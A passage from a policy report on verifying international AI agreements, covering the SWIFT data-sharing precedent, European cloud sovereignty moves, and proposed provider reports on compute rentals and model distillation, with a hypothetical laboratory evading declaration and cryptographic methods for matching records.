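SWIFT's customers also stayed. The network carried about 4 billion messages in 2010, compared with 2.5 billion in 2005. Banks had no comparable network to move to, so their staying is weak evidence that they approved. They did obtain the change in where SWIFT kept their data.

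There is no such record for testing the warnings of lost business under the 2024 proposal, because the rule never took effect. The Department's cost tables did not include lost sales. Synergy put the European cloud market at about €61 billion in 2024, so the three American companies' 70 percent share was worth roughly €43 billion. If they lost 1 percent of that, they would lose about €430 million in revenue a year, more than twice the Department's highest estimate of the rule's total cost.

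European governments have become more willing to pay for alternatives since 2025. That May, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without French approval, although he said this had not happened.

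In October 2025 the European Commission invited bids for "sovereign" cloud services for EU institutions, worth up to €180 million over six years. The French government announced in January 2026 that its civil servants would replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French service by 2027. In September 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, a French developer of language models.

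The Commission's contract is worth about €30 million a year, or 0.05% of the European cloud market. American companies are also competing for customers who want more independence. In January 2026, Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Brandenburg, where customers can move from the American region while still paying Amazon. The new cloud has its own European management and is part of a planned €7.8 billion investment.

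The staff of the court that lost its email worried less about an American official reading their messages than about losing the account, a fear that privacy rules do not address. Under the November 2026 chip rule, the American licensing office has both powers. The rule does not target European customers, but they can see how the same powers might be used on them.

Cloud customers responded slowly after 2013, but customers of model APIs could respond faster if their prompts became subject to reporting. A company may need months to move ten years of records out of one cloud, whereas one that only sends requests to a model can often redirect its software to another provider in an afternoon, or run an open-weight model on its own machines.

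### Trust in a treaty and trust in one state

Despite the warnings about lost business, customers might accept an agreement between governments even if they would not accept American access alone. The SWIFT case offers some support for this. Parliament rejected the interim deal but accepted a treaty five months later, and European authorities' monthly use of it eventually rose to more than five times the initial rate. In 2010 Europe also obtained a say over each request and a person with the power to stop a search, which it had lacked when the Treasury ordered the data in secret.

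The SWIFT agreement is reciprocal only in its results. European police receive leads, but no European office holds matching records of American payments. The negotiators left room for a European system, but the European Commission decided in 2013 not to propose one. A reciprocal AI treaty could go further and require the same reports from both sides, so a laboratory in Munich could know that its American competitors were filing on the same terms.

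An agreement on access to data remains vulnerable if one party seems to have another way to get the data. The European Parliament's *Resolution on the suspension of the TFTP agreement* (2013) asked for the SWIFT agreement to be suspended after reports that the NSA had tapped payment messages directly. It passed in October 2013 by 280 votes to 254, with 30 abstentions, but the Commission did not suspend the agreement. The Treasury has since assured reviewers that no American agency has collected the messages from SWIFT in Europe except under the agreement. A European overseer can read every entry in the Treasury's search log but cannot check what the NSA does elsewhere.

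An AI treaty would need a similar promise covering all of a government's agencies, and customers would have similar difficulty knowing whether it was being kept. Agencies could obtain the same customer lists through separate national powers, such as export licensing and intelligence collection. The treaty might then protect foreign companies only from the one office that had agreed to follow its rules.

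European courts would not automatically defer to a treaty either. In 2017 the Court of Justice stopped an agreement on sending airline passengers' data to Canada because several of its provisions went further than necessary, and governments had to negotiate again. The SWIFT negotiators wrote into the preamble of their agreement that it set no precedent for "any other form of data".

The arrangement would also be harder to repeat with China. The European overseer works inside the Treasury, and the United States can refuse a candidate or deny a clearance. The United States and Europe were allies with a common interest in finding terrorists. It is hard to imagine a Chinese official inside the US Commerce Department with the power to block searches, or an American with that power in the equivalent office in Beijing. Staff of the treaty body could take that role, provided both governments let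 them see the search logs.

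## What a provider's report under an AI agreement could contain

Most published plans for verifying an AI agreement rely on inspectors, chip registers and monitoring devices. Few include reports from cloud companies on their customers, and customers of model APIs barely appear in the plans.

### What the published proposals ask of providers

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of AI chip locations. Five would require reports on the use of computing, two would use financial intelligence, and two would require cloud companies to run KYC checks. The comparison has no category for checks on API customers.

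*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) is one of the two proposals with KYC checks. Large cloud companies would check every customer that used more than a set amount of computing. The customer would have to prove its identity, document its planned AI projects and confirm that it followed safety rules. The provider would log all use, turn away customers that had not passed, and report suspicious activity to oversight bodies. Governments or an international regulator could impose these duties.

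The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty that relies much less on knowing the customer. The customer's identity matters less if inspectors can establish what the chips are computing. Under the draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, each state would register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and update the register at least every 90 days. It would also report any training run above 10²² operations before the run began, and give the treaty body's staff supervised access to the code and data. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Data centre operators might also have to declare what their chips were doing, and the treaty body could rerun some of the work to check.

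MIRI's draft would still let customers in non-member states rent monitored chips, though it mentions the option of cutting off their access to rented chips and model APIs. It lists "governing through the cloud", a reference to Heim and colleagues' study, among the steps governments could take now. It also describes a possible path to the full treaty, with an early stage in which the United States and China notify each other of major training runs. Provider reports would be most useful at that stage, when a treaty body would have declarations to check but no inspectors in the data centres.

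In a survey also published by MIRI, Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do, and inspectors verify enough of it to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run. A cloud company's billing records could supply part of that register.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, of which financial intelligence is the closest to a provider's report. Banks would flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, and governments would compare these with customs data. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that buyers could evade this by using shell companies. A laboratory that rented its chips might also escape notice, because it would buy no hardware.

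*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification: security features in the chips, two kinds of monitoring device, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. None of them depends on a cloud company's account of its customers. The layers are designed for the worst case, in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and customers all help a government deceive the treaty body. Provider reports would help mainly in the easier case of cross-border rentals.

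Governments discussed much looser arrangements in November 2026. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China did not sign. Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

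### Four kinds of report

An agreement could ask providers for yearly totals, reports on large training runs, reports on suspected distillation, and answers to specific questions. The table sketches how each might work.

| Report | Main fields | Route | Breach it could reveal | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly totals by country | Chip-hours by type of chip, and tokens by model, for each country where customers have their ultimate parent | Providers send figures for each customer to the national authority, which declares only the totals | A state's companies used much more foreign computing than the state declared | A provider's sales, if the country has only one large provider |
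| Threshold report on a large training run | Customer's code, parent's country, number and type of chips, site, dates, planned and metered operations | Provider to national authority before the run, with monthly updates; authority to treaty body within days | A training run that the customer's state did not declare | The size, timing and place of a laboratory's project |
| Suspicion report on distillation | Number of linked accounts, evidence for the links, tokens by model and day; the suspected customer on a separate page | API company to national authority, which checks the evidence and passes it on | Copying of a model that the agreement protects | Honest customers linked by mistake, and the company's methods of detection |
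| Answer to a specific question | Whether the provider served a named company, then dates, chips and tokens | Treaty body to national authorities, to providers, and back | Undeclared rentals by a firm already under suspicion | The suspicion itself, to everyone who receives the question |

The threshold report could start from the fields in § 7.308 of the 2024 proposal and add the number of chips, the site and the metered total. Payment details, telephone numbers and IP addresses could stay with the provider until somebody needed them.

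The agreement would also have to define an operation. MIRI's draft counts the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the actual number in the format the chips used, whichever is higher, so a laboratory could not lower its total by training in 8-bit numbers.

The provider can report most of these figures without access to the customer's code. As Egan and Heim point out, the customer specifies the number of chips and the rental period when it places the order. The customer's stated purpose is much harder to verify, partly because some cloud services use "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for the provider to see the customer's data. The form should therefore mark the purpose as the customer's own statement. The provider could add its own judgement of whether the work looked like training, though Heim and colleagues note that customers could alter their workloads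 to avoid some checks, probably with some loss of performance.

A report of distillation (training a model on another model's answers) reveals a breach only if the agreement restricts distillation. MIRI's draft would treat distillation like any other training, but has no rule against a member's companies buying the answers. To stop such copying, an agreement would have to specify which models it protected and how much use counted as copying. Even without such a rule, a report could help explain how a state with few chips had obtained a strong model. The reports should cover groups of linked accounts, because most reports on single accounts would concern honest customers.

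Providers could tell customers about some of these reports. The 2024 proposal, in the text that AGORA reproduces, required a CIP to cover how the provider would notify customers when it disclosed their identifying information. A laboratory that rents 20,000 chips would lose little by knowing that its provider had filed a threshold report, and could correct mistakes in it. However, a customer distilling a model who learned of a suspicion report could close its accounts and open new ones.

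### One firm in three countries

Suppose an agreement requires states to declare every training run above 10²⁶ operations before it starts. Cloud companies must report any rental that could reach a quarter of that number, because customers may split a run across rentals. A laboratory in state A wants to carry out a training run above the declaration threshold in secret, and A declares nothing.

The laboratory rents 20,000 H100s in state B through one subsidiary and 15,000 in state C through another, both from 1 January to 31 March. A contractor also opens 2,000 accounts with an API company in B, using other people's names, and buys 40 million answers to use as training data. With the same assumptions as in the earlier calculations, the rented chips perform:

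- in B, 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations
- in C, 15,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁵ operations
- together, about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

If governments had 90 days after the end of the year to report, as they do for chemicals, the treaty body would receive the yearly totals a year after the run ended, which would be too late. B's total would include 43.2 million chip-hours for this laboratory and C's would include 32.4 million. If customers from A normally rented 60 million chip-hours a year in B, the increase would be obvious, but a few hundred growing start-ups could also have caused it. The API purchases would not appear under A, because the contractor registered the accounts elsewhere.

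The threshold reports would arrive much sooner. If the laboratory signed both contracts on 1 December and the providers had 15 days to report, the authorities in B and C would know about the rentals two weeks before the run began. Each report would name a different subsidiary and show a run well below 10²⁶ operations. The treaty body could add the figures only if both providers had identified the same parent company.

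Suppose they had, and the treaty body asked A for an explanation. MIRI's draft gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge such an inquiry and five days to clarify. A might reply that its laboratory was training two separate models, each too small to declare. The reports alone could not disprove this. But 35,000 chips in two countries can train one model only if the sites keep exchanging data, so the treaty body could ask both providers how much data had passed between the sites.

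Meanwhile the API company in B notices that its 2,000 accounts share 40 payment cards. It files a suspicion report giving the number of answers, but does not know who controls the accounts. It also finds that the requests came from twelve servers belonging to the cloud company in B. The API company cannot see who rented those servers, and the cloud company has no reason to check.

The treaty body could connect the two sets of records by asking B's authority who had rented the twelve servers on the dates in the suspicion report. If the cloud company named the laboratory's subsidiary, the treaty body would know that a single parent company had rented 35,000 chips and probably obtained 40 million answers from another company's model. This would justify asking for an inspection, though it would not prove that the laboratory had trained one model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

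A should also have to declare the run even though none of the chips are on its territory. MIRI's draft puts this duty on the state with jurisdiction over whoever conducts the run. The subsidiary in B might be a company under B's law, so A could argue that B had the duty. An agreement could prevent this dispute by requiring the ultimate parent's state to declare the run and the provider's state to report the rental.

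### Matching records without sharing names

B and C might refuse to send the names of foreign customers to an international organisation. The treaty body could still add up a customer's rentals if both reports used the same code for the customer's parent company.

The obvious way to make a code is to hash the company's name. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody can run the function backwards to recover the text. If the providers in B and C both hashed the parent's name, the treaty body would receive two identical strings.

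But anyone who wanted to identify the company could hash the names of all the companies it might be and look for a match. If there are 300 million registered companies in the world, a computer that calculates a billion hashes per second could hash all their names in about a third of a second. Hashed server addresses are hardly safer, since the older and still common format has only about 4.3 billion addresses, which the same computer could try in under five seconds. Comparing hashes also misses true matches, because "Example Ltd" and "Example Limited" produce completely different hashes.

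An official company number would solve the spelling problem. Many financial firms already use the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code for companies. These codes are public, however, so hashing them would not hide a company's identity.

Instead, a central registry could give each large customer's parent company a random code. The providers in B and C would both report the laboratory under the same code, such as 4471, and the treaty body would add the two figures without learning the laboratory's name. It would ask the registry for the name only if the total passed 10²⁶ operations. All the states would have to use the same registry, because if each issued its own codes, the laboratory would have different codes in B and C. The registry would be an obvious target for spies. Because few laboratories can afford to rent 35,000 chips, an expert might also guess the name from the size of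 the rental alone.

Private set intersection works without a central list. Each provider converts its customers' official numbers into other numbers by a public rule and chooses a secret number of its own. If *h* stands for the laboratory's parent company, and the providers' secrets are *a* and *b*, the method relies on the fact that

(*h*ᵃ)ᵇ = (*h*ᵇ)ᵃ.

The calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime number. In a toy version, the prime is 23, *h* is 4, and the secrets are 3 for B's provider and 5 for C's:

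1. B's provider calculates 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18, and sends 18 to C's provider.
2. C's provider calculates 18⁵, which leaves 3.
3. C's provider also calculates 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves 12, and sends 12 to B's provider.
4. B's provider calculates 12³ = 1,728, which also leaves 3.

When the providers compare results, the two 3s show that they share a customer. Real systems can use primes hundreds of digits long, so C's provider cannot work out B's secret from the numbers it receives. Without that secret, it cannot test a list of guessed names as it could with simple hashes.

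But it could add the guessed names to its own customer list before the comparison. If it entered 10,000 companies that were not its customers, it would learn which of them rented from B's provider. The treaty body could limit the length of each list and require a signed contract for every entry, but a government that controlled a provider could still forge the contracts.

Even from an honest match, C's provider learns that its customer also uses a competitor. The providers could avoid this by sending the results only to the treaty body. More complex methods can add up encrypted figures and reveal only whether the total exceeds the limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers a similar choice for human auditors, who could receive anything from a single yes or no to unlimited intermediate results. Giving them less information limits what they can leak but makes it harder to find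 out why a result was wrong.

None of these methods would connect the two reports if the laboratory had rented in C through a shell company with no visible link to its parent.

### When a government filters or invents reports

B's national authority might remove the laboratory from its report because B is an ally of A, or because B wants to protect a profitable cloud industry. One remedy is to send reports by two routes. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes that the companies responsible for AI chips report their computing use both to their home governments and directly to an international agency. Later, the hardware would also report to the agency. If B's authority deleted an entry, its report would differ from the one the company sent directly to the agency.

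This works if the authority deletes a report that the company filed honestly. But B could also order the company to leave the laboratory out of both copies, and might make it a crime to reveal the order. Reports from the hardware would be harder to falsify, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that monitoring on or around the chips will probably remain possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress.

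Compute accounting is a separate check. Suppose the laboratory's 20,000 chips in B are in a data centre with 50,000 chips in total. Over 90 days, the site has 108 million chip-hours available, so omitting the laboratory from the report leaves 43.2 million, or 40 percent, unexplained. If B claims that those chips were idle, an inspector can check the claim against the electricity meter. B could instead attribute the hours to an invented domestic customer, which would be harder to disprove because no other government would have a record of that customer to compare with the report.

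The check also depends on knowing where the data centres are, because a cloud company that nobody has identified will not appear in anyone's accounts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that there are 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners. The remaining 3.4 million or so belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

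B might also invent a report, for example by claiming that a laboratory in a rival state had rented 30,000 chips. The treaty could require customers to sign each monthly usage statement with a digital key registered in their own country. B could not forge the signature, so an unsigned report would carry less weight. But a laboratory hiding a run would sign as its shell company or refuse to sign, so a missing signature would not show whether the report was false.

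Providers could also send the treaty body a digital fingerprint of each month's records, calculated with a random number so that nobody could guess the contents from it. If B rewrote the records after a dispute began, they would no longer match the fingerprint. The fingerprint would not reveal records that were false from the start.

Checking a report might ultimately require a visit to the data centre. Under MIRI's draft, a state must admit inspectors within 24 hours of a challenge, and can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year. But the executive council must approve each one by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block inspections on its own territory, and the two countries together host most of the largest cloud companies and many of the leading laboratories. Staff who know that a report is false could still contact the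 treaty body. The draft protects them and offers them asylum, but those who fear their own government might not trust these promises enough to come forward.

### Accusations against competitors

An API company that reports distillation is often accusing a competitor. A report that led to an inspection or sanctions could delay the competitor's next model even if the accusation was wrong.

Reporting the number of linked accounts separately from the suspect's name, as the table suggests, would reduce this risk. The national authority could pass on the number at once and withhold the name until independent experts had examined the evidence. The API company would have to preserve the relevant conversations, and the accused laboratory would have a right to reply. The agreement could also require the company to report domestic customers whose accounts met the same criteria, so that it could not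 report only foreign ones.

For an examination to be fair, the accused laboratory must see at least some of the evidence, but this may show distillers how to avoid detection. Experts from a neutral country could examine the evidence on the laboratory's behalf, but China would have to trust their judgement, and the API company would have to trust them with its methods. Penalties for careless accusations would help, but a company that feared them might stop reporting cases it could not prove, so an ordinary mistake should carry no penalty.

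Cloud companies have an incentive to protect valuable customers. They would have less room to do so if they based their reports on the number of chips and operations instead of their opinion of the customer.

### Reports as a source of intelligence

Under MIRI's draft, the treaty body would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China, which would use it alongside their own intelligence for their own verification. MIRI expects both countries to insist on this, and it may be right. But if Malaysia reported that a French laboratory had rented 15,000 chips in Johor, American and Chinese intelligence agencies would learn about the project.

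The draft also lets states sabotage or attack AI hardware as a last resort against a serious violation. A report that gave the address of a data centre and the dates of a training run could therefore help an attacker as well as an inspector. But the address of a large site is not much of a secret, because satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Satellites cannot show who is renting the chips, so the customer's name needs more protection than the site's address.

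States could also abuse specific questions. A state that wanted to know where a rival's laboratory rented its chips could claim to suspect a violation and have the treaty body ask every member. To prevent this, the treaty body could require evidence before sending a question, limit how many questions each state could prompt, and send each one only to countries with data centres large enough for the suspected run. It could also keep a log of questions for independent overseers, as is done for searches under the SWIFT agreement. But strict evidence requirements would delay honest inquiries, and a 90-day run leaves little time to argue about whether a question is justified.

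The treaty body could keep the answers to itself and tell member states only whether it had found a discrepancy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that states may trust a third party more easily than a rival government to act in good faith. But an independent body would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence capabilities of a major state. The study suggests a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. Such an office could also review provider reports, although its staff would still work for one of the governments concerned.

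Confidentiality rules like those of the chemical weapons treaty would limit what the treaty body's staff could disclose. They would have less effect on the national authority, which would see each report first and, like BIS, might also run export controls. A treaty could forbid using the reports for export licensing, and keeping them in a separate office with its own files would make such use harder. But a laboratory would struggle to prove a violation, because an official who had read its report could usually find another reason to refuse a licence.
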